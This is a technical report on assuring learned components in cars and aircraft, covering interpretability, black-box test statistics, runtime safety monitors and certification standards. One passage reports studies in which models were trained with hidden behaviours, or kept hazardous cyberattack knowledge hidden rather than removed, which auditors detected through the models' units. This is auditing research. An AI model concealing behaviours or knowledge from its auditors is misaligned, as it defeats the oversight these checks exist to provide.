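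Thirty inputs form 435 pairs. The algorithm can search them all and show the expert only the few it uses. But some problems depend on many inputs at once, and no set of small plots will capture them.

### Reading the network's own units

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained network calculates its outputs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) hope that progress in this field will provide greater assurance about how AI systems behave. Researchers in the field study the network that people will use, so they don't need a second model. But their description of it is also a kind of surrogate, and it can leave things out.

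In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers made small language models easier to describe by forcing most of the weights to be zero during training, so that each unit has only a few connections. For a given task, they then removed as much of the model as they could without losing the ability to do the task, and studied the remaining circuit.

One task was to close a string of text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Some units in the circuit detect quotation marks and whether they are single or double. A later step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. For another task, which involved counting open brackets, the researchers saw that the circuit averaged a signal over the preceding text. They predicted that longer texts would dilute the signal and cause mistakes, and the model made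 those mistakes.

The bracket example is white-box testing in Wachenfeld and Winner's sense, because people understood part of a network and used that understanding to find a fault. But the models were small, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while large models have thousands of times as many.

Researchers have also made progress with ordinary networks. For years, many thought that individual units were a poor starting point, because a unit may respond to unrelated things. One well-known unit in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that networks use the same units for unrelated concepts when they have more concepts to represent than units.

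*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this, although Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for it. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the language model Qwen3-32B and treated each unit's positive and negative outputs as separate halves. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of units interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

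A unit with a single function can still respond to more inputs than a tester would expect. One unit first responded to the letters "iy", but during training its responses extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A tester who knew only the unit's original function would not think to test that phrase.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the estimates preliminary. The percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what the reader considers one job. Cammarata advises against treating them as a precise score.

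*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly how much the descriptions capture. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its units for each piece of text. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the unit outputs examined increased the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents write a short description of what each unit does. To test a description, they switched the unit off and replaced its outputs with ones that another model predicted from the description alone. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, at least when the unit was strongly active. The other 27% is behaviour that the description misses. Weaker outputs are harder to describe, and the researchers acknowledge that some units have several unrelated functions.

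Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a unit contributed two unrelated concepts to the model's output at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One unit in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. An automated description of when the unit is active didn't mention "John", so a reviewer who relied on it would have missed what the two cases have in common.

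Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread over many units. The model usually gets a fact wrong only after many units are changed, although those units generally represent related concepts. A reviewer therefore can't check a fact by finding the one unit that stores it.

For a narrow task, the relevant units can be few enough to study. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 units were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to its subject, as in "the keys are". But larger models have more units to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and counted how many units each needs to keep its loss within 2.9% of normal. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of units needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each piece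 of text rose about twentyfold.

### Why these descriptions can't yet pass a component

For a pass-or-fail test, an assessor would need a requirement for the network's internals, a way to measure whether the network meets it, and some idea of how often the measurement is wrong. None of these studies provides all three. An assessor who knows that 90% of the units have one main function can't infer from that how often the network brakes in emergencies. As with the trees in a random forest, people may understand each unit without knowing what all of them do together.

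The averages can also miss rare failures. Loss that rises by 2.9% on average over ordinary text may rise much more on an unusual input for which the weak outputs matter. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that researchers originally turned to interpretability partly because models can behave in new ways in unexpected situations. A description that works on familiar text may fail in those situations.

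The same methods can provide reasons to fail a model. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), compared the units of models trained to have hidden behaviours with those of the original models, which helped an auditor find the behaviours. The study also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it, which a test of the models' answers alone could miss.

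*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its focus from fully understanding networks to detecting unwanted behaviour and finding its causes. An investigator can find the cause of one failure by understanding a small part of a network, but an assessor who wanted to pass a component based on its internals would also have to rule out dangerous behaviour in all the other parts.

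## What can be shown about a component that stays a black box?

Testers can run a component even if nobody can read it or prove anything about it. What they learn from passed tests depends on how many they ran, how they chose them, and whether the component will face the same situations in use.

### What a series of passed tests establishes

Suppose a component fails on a share *p* of all inputs, and a tester picks *n* inputs at random, each independently of the others. A single test passes with probability 1 − p, so all *n* tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with *n* passes at 95% confidence, the tester sets this probability to 5%:

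(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is about −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. If 300 random tests all pass, the tester can be 95% confident that the component fails on at most about 1% of inputs.

The brake tree from the earlier examples fails to brake in a triangle with an area of 50, which is 1.3% of the input space's area of 3,800. A tester who picks gaps and speeds at random needs 227 tests for a 95% chance of hitting the triangle. The leaf-by-leaf check found the same fault with certainty in five steps.

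| Share of inputs that trigger the fault | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting it |
|---|---|
| 1.3% (the brake tree) | 227 |
| 0.66% (the two-unit brake network) | 454 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a million | 3 million |
| One in a billion | 3 billion |

The formula doesn't contain the number of inputs, so a component with a thousand inputs needs no more tests than one with two, as long as the fault takes up the same share of the input space. But faults that depend on many inputs tend to take up a tiny share. If a fault appears only when each of three inputs lies in a particular tenth of its range, it affects one case in a thousand. With six such inputs, it affects one in a million.

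The result also holds only for independent tests. A camera that records 20 pictures per second produces 3,000 pictures in two and a half minutes, but nearly all of them show the same road in the same light, so they count as far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

A more common problem is that testers draw their inputs from different situations than the component will meet in use. If 3,000 independent recordings from city traffic produce no failure, the failure rate in the city has an upper bound of about 0.1%. But if the situations that trigger a fault are 20 times as common on motorways, the failure rate there could be 2%, and the test results would not show it.

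A small set of tests can establish little about a component. Even if an airbag component handled 40 new crashes correctly, it could still get 7% of such crashes wrong. The 40 crashes that Wachenfeld and Winner describe were training data, so they can't serve as independent tests.

### Failure rates that are too low to measure

Safety-critical systems often have to fail far less often than once in a million cases. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long testers would wait to see a failure in a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Testers running ten copies at once would expect to wait 114,155 years for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would still expect to wait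 114 years.

Fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement doesn't avoid this. Butler and Finelli tried it with data from an experiment in which a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued and the program processed ten inputs per second, it would meet the target after 23 repairs. But by then the remaining faults would be so rare that finding the last one would take 340,000 years.

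Testing is more feasible for a system that rarely has to act and is quick to test. If a system receives one input per day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, it would need only 1.3 years of testing. An airbag partly fits this description, because crashes are rare and testers can quickly feed recorded sensor readings into the component. However, it also has to avoid firing at any moment during ordinary driving, and somebody has to decide the right output for each crash.

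Kalra and Paddock made a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and, at the human rate, involve about 96 deaths.

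Ten years later, one company has almost reached the first of these distances. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures work out to about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Even with so few crashes, chance can't explain the difference, because an exact 95% interval for Waymo's expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

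This is strong evidence about a system that outsiders can't look inside, though its developers collected most of it after putting the cars on the road. But it describes an average, and a system with a very low crash rate can still make the same mistake repeatedly in one kind of situation. Waymo's human benchmarks cover surface streets and exclude freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three cars had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions, but its cars had done similar things in May and continued to do so after corrective measures.

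Sataua also quotes MIT researcher Bryan Reimer, who points out that Waymo's software and vehicles keep changing, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. A component that stays fixed after approval has this problem only when a new version replaces it. Strictly speaking, the count of failure-free tests then restarts at zero, unless the developer can show that the change doesn't affect the old results.

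#### What testers know before they start

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses no information about a car except how far it has driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor finds it more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence developers already had, since nobody would build a car without extensive precautions.

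The brake tree shows how much this can matter. Suppose an engineer has good reason to think that the tree is 90% likely to have no fault and 10% likely to have one that affects 1.3% of inputs. After 57 passed tests, the probability of a fault falls below 5%. Without any prior confidence, the engineer would want 227 tests. (The two numbers answer slightly different questions, because 227 is the number of tests that would very probably have exposed the fault if it existed.)

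The result is reliable only if the initial 90% is justified. For a small tree, an engineer can justify that figure by reviewing the conditions. For an unreadable network, the engineer has to rely on the quality of the training data or the record of earlier versions, which makes the figure harder to defend. Interpretability can therefore reduce the number of black-box tests a component needs, even though the tests don't use the internals.

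### Getting more out of each test

If random tests are too inefficient, testers can choose inputs more carefully or compare outputs in ways that reduce the need for an expert.

**Combinatorial testing** covers every combination of values within each small group of inputs. Suppose a car can be tested on a dry or wet road, on a straight or curved one, and by day or by night. There are eight possible combinations, but four drives cover every pair of conditions: dry, straight, day; dry, curved, night; wet, straight, night; and wet, curved, day.

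The reduction in tests is much larger with more conditions. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated drives by 32 attributes, such as the type of road, the weather and the speed of the car. Running all of the more than four billion combinations, at 20 minutes each, would take more than 160,000 years. Ninety drives covered every pair of values. Testing only pairs misses faults that need three conditions at once, such as a wet curve at night, unless a test happens to include all three.

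**Metamorphic testing** checks how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. If both the gap and the closing speed double, the time to collision stays the same, so the brake component should make the same decision. A collision is 0.8 seconds away both at a gap of 16 metres and a closing speed of 20 m/s and at 32 metres and 40 m/s, but the brake tree brakes only in the first case. The tester can see that something is wrong without knowing which decision is correct.

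This saves the tester from having to judge each output, but it doesn't make the fault easier to find. If the tester picks the first input at random and doubles it, only 1.4% of pairs expose the dangerous triangle. Other relations miss it altogether. Once the tree brakes, it always keeps braking if the gap shrinks or the speed rises, as it should, so a test of those relations would pass.

**Back-to-back testing** runs two components on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. The brake tree and the original two-unit brake network disagree on 5.9% of inputs. In about one in nine disagreements, the tree fails to brake when it must. In the rest, it brakes earlier than necessary, which is harmless. An expert who reviews only the disagreements would find a dangerous case after about nine reviews on average, compared with 76 for randomly chosen inputs.

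But back-to-back testing would never expose the network's fault, because the triangle where the network fails to brake lies entirely inside the tree's. Whenever the network is dangerously wrong, the tree is too. This could easily happen with real models if both learned from recordings with few emergencies at long range. Butler and Finelli raise a related objection to systems that run several separately written programs and take a vote. Such a system is extremely reliable only if the programs fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this for very rare failures.

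Comparing the outputs of real networks can produce many useful test cases. Pei and colleagues found hundreds of images on which digit-recognition networks disagreed. They searched for these images using gradients, which requires access to the networks' internals, but a tester could compare the outputs without that access.

**Search-based testing** uses the result of each test to choose the next one. The software scores how close a test came to failure, changes the input slightly and keeps changes that bring it closer. For the brake tree, the score could be the time to collision in cases where the component doesn't brake. A search might take four tests instead of a couple of hundred, going from (60, 30), with 2 seconds left, to (50, 34) with 1.47 seconds, (42, 38) with 1.11 seconds, and (36, 39) with 0.92 seconds, where the component violates its requirement.

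The method works well here because the danger increases gradually towards the fault. If a network failed only on a small isolated patch of inputs, the surrounding scores would not guide the search towards it. Searching also gets harder when a network has more inputs, as SobolBox's weaker results on the sentence classifiers suggest.

Driving simulators add another difficulty, because a search can easily create accidents that no driver could avoid. If another car cuts in two metres ahead at high speed, a collision doesn't show that the component is faulty. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, therefore calculate difficult cases in which safe driving is still possible. At a junction, for example, they use the car's braking and acceleration to work out where it has to switch from being able to stop to being able to cross safely.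 A car that travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop, so a test that starts 25 metres before the junction is hard but fair. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

Li and colleagues tested four learned autopilots in this way and found safety problems in all of them, including accidents, traffic violations and cars leaving the road. They also tested the autopilots on the Carla Leaderboard, a standard set of simulated routes. Its scores didn't separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones, and it had limited ability to detect hazards in the critical situations. Testers who understand the task well can thus learn a good deal about a component they can't read, because the calculation concerns the physics of driving and not the network.

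### Testing a component alone or while it drives

In offline testing, testers give a component recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. In online testing, the component controls a real or simulated vehicle, so each output affects the next input. Offline tests need fewer resources, and machine-learning developers rely on them heavily.

Ul Haq and colleagues compared offline and online testing on three publicly available networks that steer a car from camera images. They ran each network through 90 simulated drives. A network passed the offline test if its steering angle was wrong by less than 2.5 degrees on average, and passed the online test if the car stayed within about one metre of the centre of its lane.

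| Network | Passed both | Passed offline only | Passed online only | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

Altogether, the networks passed 194 offline tests but failed 150 of the same drives online. In the two cases where they passed only the online test, the road was so short that the drive ended before the car had gone far enough off course to fail.

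The offline tests missed these failures because small errors add up. The images in an offline test come from a well-driven route, so the network never gets the view from where its own mistakes would have taken the car, as it does in an online test. In one drive, the steering angle was never wrong by more than one degree, yet the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of its lane. The researchers estimate that a constant error of 2.5 degrees takes a car travelling at 30 km/h about a metre off course in 2.7 seconds. With an error of one degree, this would take about seven seconds.

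Ul Haq and colleagues then tried to find conditions under which offline testing would be enough. After more than 700 drives and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting that offline and online tests would agree was right only 71% of the time. They concluded that offline results can't reduce the amount of online testing.

A simulator can mislead testers too. When the researchers compared simulated drives with similar real recordings, the average steering errors of Autumn and Komanda each differed by less than 2.5 degrees between the two in over 95% of cases. For Chauffeur, this was true in only 66% of cases, and its errors in the other cases were always larger in the simulator. The three networks come from a 2016 competition, and a better network would presumably pass more of the online tests. But errors can accumulate with any controller, so even a readable decision tree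 that steered a car would need online tests.

### Four ways to restrict a learned component

If testers can't show that a component behaves well everywhere, engineers can limit what it can do. Wachenfeld and Winner list four countermeasures from Otte's 2013 review.

The first approach is to split a problem with many inputs into submodels with few inputs, so that experts can interpret and check each one, as Nusser and colleagues did for airbags. Engineers have to do this before training, and it replaces the black box instead of restricting it.

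A reference solution is a conventional method against which engineers can analyse the learned component. For the brake, this could be a time-to-collision calculation. The reference doesn't have to be as good as the learned component in every respect. A simple formula can't predict whether the driver ahead is about to pull away, but engineers can use it to identify outputs that are clearly unsafe.

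Engineers can also limit the values of inputs, outputs and internal states, for instance to the ranges in the training data. If the training data include no gaps below 5 metres, a conventional system takes over below that distance. But separate limits for each input don't exclude unfamiliar combinations. The brake network fails at a gap of 34 metres and a closing speed of 36 m/s, though each value is within its range. Otte's limits may therefore depend on other variables, so that, for example, the maximum speed varies with the gap. California's restriction on Waymo does something similar on a larger scale by limiting the cars to roads where they have a better record.

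The fourth countermeasure limits how fast these values may change. If the closing speed is at most 40 m/s, the gap can't shrink by more than 4 metres in a tenth of a second. If it appears to drop from 80 metres to 20 in that time, a sensor has probably failed or another car has cut in, and the component shouldn't treat the reading as routine. Engineers can also limit how quickly a network may turn the steering wheel. This prevents sudden swerves but may stop the car from avoiding a child who runs into the road.

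Wachenfeld and Winner note that each of these measures restricts the potential of machine learning in order to make the learned model testable.

### A readable monitor around an unreadable model

A monitor is a separate component that checks a running model and overrides it if necessary. Monitors are often based on reference solutions and limits. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) recommends such "safety cages", along with simulated tests of the whole system, based on a review of research on safety-critical machine learning and workshops with Swedish automotive experts.

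The original brake network could have a monitor with two rules. As before, the car must brake if a collision is less than 1 second away, and it must not brake if a collision is more than 3 seconds away.

```
if v > x:             brake
else if x > 3 * v:    do not brake
else:                 follow the network
```

An engineer can check this program by reading it. The first line guarantees the first requirement and the second line guarantees the second, whatever the network outputs. The program now uses the network's output only when a collision is 1 to 3 seconds away, which covers 40% of the input space. The network's errors in the faulty triangle no longer matter, because the monitor brakes there.

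Engineers can thus make a white-box argument for the safety of a component that contains a black box. They no longer have to show that the network always brakes in time, but they do have to show that

- the monitor's rules cover the requirements,
- it receives correct values for *x* and *v*,
- it can always override the network in time, and
- braking is a safe response.

The second condition is the hardest to meet for a car that relies on cameras. If the network that misses a pedestrian also supplies the monitor with the gap, the monitor won't brake for that pedestrian, so it needs another source for the gap, such as radar. A radar-based monitor doesn't have to recognize pedestrians, because it can brake for anything solid in the lane. That makes it easier to specify, but it may also brake for a harmless metal plate.

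A monitor may also fail to override the network. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors around a learned driving system in two dangerous encounters. When animals crossed the road, a rule-based monitor correctly requested braking, but the component that selects between proposals chose the learned plan, and the car hit the animals. Another monitor, which measured the network's uncertainty, didn't react to the animals. It also failed to stop the car for a pedestrian because it needed three consecutive warnings before it could intervene. The rule-based monitor prevented a collision with the pedestrian. An assessor therefore has to examine the connection between the monitor and the brakes as carefully as the monitor's rules, although two encounters are too few to show which monitor is best overall.

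The argument also requires the monitor to be readable. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes monitors based on a learned boundary between safe and unsafe states. Such a monitor can be useful, but assessors then need evidence for a second model that they can't simply read.

### What a monitor costs in availability

Availability is the share of time a system does its job, and every unnecessary intervention reduces it. If a monitor checks a car's plan ten times a second and raises one false alarm per million checks, it will stop the car needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a car that stops in a fast lane can cause an accident.

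Current monitors for complex learned systems often have much higher rates of false alarms. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors that compare a driving model's written reasoning with the route it plans. In a set of 9 unsafe and 91 safe plans, these monitors wrongly flagged between 18 and 44 of the safe ones, depending on the version. A car that rejected even a fifth of its safe plans would hardly be usable. Conventional safety monitors that don't read the reasoning flagged at most four of the unsafe plans, and some flagged none, though nine unsafe plans are too few for precise conclusions.

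A good monitor can still prevent many accidents. In *Dual Stress* (2026), a monitor raised an alarm before 85 simulated collisions. When the simulations were repeated with full braking from the moment of the alarm, 82 of those collisions didn't happen. The experiment doesn't yet compare this with braking at other times, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the timing of the alarm.

The cost of monitoring a black-box model depends as much on the response to an alarm as on the alarm itself. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots controlled by models that turn images and instructions into movements. Replacing an immediate stop and reset with a scripted recovery reduced the excess cost of the interventions by a factor of 3 to 13. Yet for the two strongest sets of robot behaviour, no monitor was shown to cost less than never intervening. As the black-box model improves, a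 monitor has fewer failures to prevent, but its false alarms still interrupt the work.

In a robot arm, the simplest response is to lock the joints. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* acknowledges that this sacrifices the task for safety. That can be reasonable in a factory, where somebody can restart the arm.

Engineers can recover some availability by letting the monitor intervene earlier and more gently. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) places a safety layer around a learned driving system and lets the two exchange information. When the safety layer had the learned system's lane information, it identified some apparent obstacles as outside the car's lane and often released the accelerator instead of making an emergency stop. In a second experiment, the safety layer sent the route planner verified obstacles in advance, and the car completed 29 of 39 drives. In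 another simulator, where the planner reacted too late or not at all, the car completed none.

If the safety layer uses lane information from the learned system, the safety argument becomes more complicated, because an assessor has to show that a wrongly placed lane cannot cancel a necessary stop. A safety layer that ignores the learned system is easier to verify but stops the car more often.

Some components have no response that is always safe. An engineer could let an airbag fire only if a simple second sensor also registers a strong deceleration. This would prevent a faulty network from firing the airbag in ordinary driving, but it could also stop the airbag from firing in a side impact that the second sensor barely registers. An airbag monitor can make one kind of mistake less likely only by making the other more likely, so the engineers have to decide which is worse.

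## What do safety standards and certification bodies require?

An engineer who has tested a learned component and built a monitor around it still has to convince an assessor. The assessor works from standards, and the main ones for aircraft and cars date from when people wrote safety-relevant software by hand.

### Why the older standards presuppose readable software

DO-178C is the standard for software in aircraft. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issued the same text as ED-12C. Developers who follow it write high-level requirements, which describe what the software has to do, and low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further information. They trace every high-level requirement to the code, and all code to a requirement. Reviewers check each step, which they can do only if they understand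 what they are reading.

The tests come from the requirements, as in black-box testing. Developers then measure structural coverage to find code the tests never ran. If no test ran a certain branch, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code does something nobody asked for.

ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, sorts safety requirements into four automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs), depending on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. Unwanted airbag deployment is commonly rated ASIL D, the highest level. The standard highly recommends inspections for ASIL B to D, and walkthroughs, which are less formal, for ASIL A.

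Both standards require more coverage where a failure would be more dangerous. The entries for ISO 26262 are the measures it highly recommends. Levels in the same column are not equivalent, because the two industries assess risk differently.

| Standard | Highest risk | | | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Level A: MC/DC | Level B: every decision both ways | Level C: every statement | Level D: none |
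| ISO 26262 | ASIL D: every branch, MC/DC | ASIL C: every branch | ASIL B: every statement and branch | ASIL A: every statement |

### Tracing a tree, a forest and a network

The brake tree from the earlier examples fits this scheme well. Its high-level requirement is to brake whenever the closing speed *v* exceeds the gap *x*. An engineer can turn each path through the tree into a low-level requirement:

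1. If x ≤ 20 and v ≤ 4, do not brake.
2. If x ≤ 20 and v > 4, brake.
3. If x > 20 and v ≤ 18, do not brake.
4. If 20 < x ≤ 30 and v > 18, brake.
5. If x > 30 and v > 18, do not brake.

The list covers every input without conflicts, and a programmer could write the code from it. Five tests are enough for full MC/DC.

The engineer took these requirements from the tree, so the code will match them even if the tree is wrong. Errors in the tree have to be found by reviewing the low-level requirements against the high-level one. Requirement 5 fails this review because the car wouldn't brake at a gap of 32 metres and a closing speed of 40 m/s. MC/DC, which measures structural coverage, missed this fault, but the review that DO-178C requires would catch it.

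Reviewers would also ask where the threshold of 30 metres comes from, since no high-level requirement mentions it. DO-178C calls such a detail a derived requirement, which developers must justify and report to the people who assess the safety of the whole system. For a learned tree, the only justification available is usually that the threshold separated the recorded cases best, which is a weak one.

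A random forest satisfies only half of this scheme. Salay and Czarnecki note that branch coverage and MC/DC apply directly to both trees and forests. But a reviewer can't compare a rule such as "vote to brake if v > 18" with the high-level requirement, because the rule determines only one tree's vote and the forest's decision depends on all the votes.

For a neural network, the low-level requirements would be a list of weights. A programmer could write code from the list, and a tester could confirm that the code matches it. But a reviewer would also have to confirm that the about 13,000 numbers in an ACAS Xu network produce sound advice on avoiding collisions, which nobody can do by reading them. Solvers can check the network against properties that somebody has written down, and DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests.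 The review is therefore a smaller obstacle for an ACAS Xu network than for one that works on camera images.

The aviation industry began by listing the ways its standards fail for learned components. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* is a gap analysis of how and why developers can't reliably use the existing standards. A working group in Toulouse, with members from Airbus, Thales, Renault, the French railways and other organizations, wrote *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021). The paper names two main differences from conventional software: learning algorithms involve chance, and data rather than instructions determine a component's behaviour.

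Both differences apply to a learned tree as much as to a network. The first also matters less for models that stay fixed after approval. Chance may affect which tree the training produces, but the finished tree always gives the same output for the same input. In their overview of techniques, Delseny and colleagues describe linear models as easily interpretable, and trees as fast and able to handle any type of data, but unstable. They also treat specifiability, explainability and verifiability as separate challenges, which fits the evidence that software can sometimes verify models that people can't explain.

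### Which methods in ISO 26262 carry over

Salay and Czarnecki reviewed the 83 methods in the software part of ISO 26262 to see which make sense for a learned component. The table shows their findings for 48 of them. The other 35 concern things such as notation, architecture and software integration.

| Kind of method | Number | With a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Coding guidelines | 8 | Not directly relevant, since nobody writes the model in a programming language |
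| Design principles for units | 10 | Poor fit, for example "no recursion" |
| Verification of units | 8 | Walkthroughs and inspections need a readable model |
| Unit testing | 5 | Four carry over, but the comparison of a design model with its code does not |
| Deriving test cases | 4 | Usable as far as a specification exists |
| Coverage of units | 3 | Branch coverage and MC/DC work for trees and forests, while networks need substitutes |
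| Detecting and handling errors | 10 | Mostly usable, some only as far as a specification exists |

The substitutes for networks include neuron coverage, which the testing report ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 also lists.

Their figures for an unreadable component with a specification, 26% of verification methods and 97% of testing methods, are weighted shares of these methods, averaged over the four ASILs. Highly recommended methods count twice, so a level with two highly recommended methods and two recommended ones would have a total weight of 6. If only one of the recommended methods remained usable, the score would be 1/6, or 17%, although a quarter of the methods were still usable.

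The scores depend on the researchers' judgement about each method, and one of those judgements is now out of date. In 2018 they could cite only early work on proving properties of learned models, and they expected that people would need to understand a model to interpret the results. That understanding proved unnecessary for ACAS Xu. If they counted formal verification as lost, 26% is probably too low for small networks with measured inputs.

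Salay and Czarnecki also propose new requirements for ISO 26262. The first is that engineers should program a component rather than train it if they can completely specify its safety requirement. For example, they would have to program a component that detects obstacles within 10 metres, but they could justify using a learned model to detect pedestrians within 10 metres because nobody can fully define a pedestrian.

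The automatic brake in the earlier examples would fail at this gate because its requirement is just v > x. This weakens the case for readable trees, since checking every leaf works best with an exact requirement, and an engineer who has one may not need a learned tree. There are exceptions, such as ACAS Xu, whose developers knew the right advice for every situation but needed a smaller way to store it.

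Another proposal is for engineers to choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and to justify any less interpretable choice in the safety case, the documented argument that the component is safe. This would add a version of Wachenfeld and Winner's preference to the standard. A further proposal is for engineers to analyse why each test passed or failed, because a network may give the right answer for the wrong reason.

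ISO 26262 is already stricter about test errors than usual practice in machine learning. Developers of learned models normally accept some errors on the test set and report an accuracy such as 98%. As Salay and Czarnecki read the standard, each of those errors is serious and needs careful assessment, whatever the ASIL.

### What EASA asks for instead of structural coverage

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper guides applicants until formal rules exist. Its central idea is "learning assurance", a set of planned steps to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the component performs well enough on data it has not seen.

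The paper sorts applications by how much authority the system has and how dangerous a failure would be. At Level 1, the system assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, it can act by itself, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3, it has full authority. The paper does not set easier objectives for readable models. It contrasts the opacity of machine learning with rule-based software, but even a five-leaf tree learned from data is machine learning.

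EASA's limits on risk also apply to every learned model. For supervised learning, which means learning from examples with known answers, EASA will not initially accept components at assurance levels A or B. For unsupervised learning, which works without such answers, it will accept only level D. DO-178C requires MC/DC only at level A, so EASA has not yet had to accept a substitute for it.

For the levels it does accept, EASA splits the work in two. The finished model has to run as a program, and for that program it expects developers to follow the ordinary software rules. At level C these require every statement to run at least once, which a single input can achieve for many networks. The evidence about the model itself comes from other sources:

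- **The operating conditions.** The test data have to cover the whole operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the component. The evaluation also has to cover all pairs of its parameters.
- **Stability.** Applicants analyse how much the trained model would differ if some training examples changed, and check whether small disturbances such as sensor noise affect its output.
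- **Robustness.** Tests include rare conditions, inputs from outside the design domain, and inputs that somebody has altered to cause an error.
- **Generalization.** Applicants state how far performance on new data may differ from performance in training, and verify this on separate test data.

#### How well coverage of the operating conditions works

A tester can apply the first of these to the automatic brake without knowing what kind of model it uses. If the tester divides gaps and speeds at every multiple of ten, there are ten bands for the gap, from 5–10 to 90–100 metres, and four for the speed, so 40 tests cover every pair of bands.

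The dangerous cases in the brake tree all lie in the cell where the gap and the speed are both between 30 and 40, and they fill half of it. One random test in that cell has a 50% chance of finding the fault in the tree and a 25% chance of finding it in the two-unit brake network. Forty random tests from anywhere in the input space would have a 41% chance with the tree and a 23% chance with the network, so dividing the input space into cells helps only a little here.

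The main advantage of covering pairs is that it can direct testers to conditions missing from their recordings. If nobody has recorded a car closing at more than 30 m/s on a vehicle 30 to 40 metres ahead, the cell for that combination is empty. Leaf coverage doesn't reveal this gap because the tree has no separate leaf for that situation. Covering pairs also keeps the number of tests manageable when there are many parameters, as it did for the simulated drives.

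#### Where the type of model still matters

The objectives are the same for all models, but some are easier to meet with a small one. Generalization is the clearest case. If an algorithm chooses one of *N* possible models on the basis of *n* independent examples, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ the model's error rate in training and its true error rate differ by no more than

√((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

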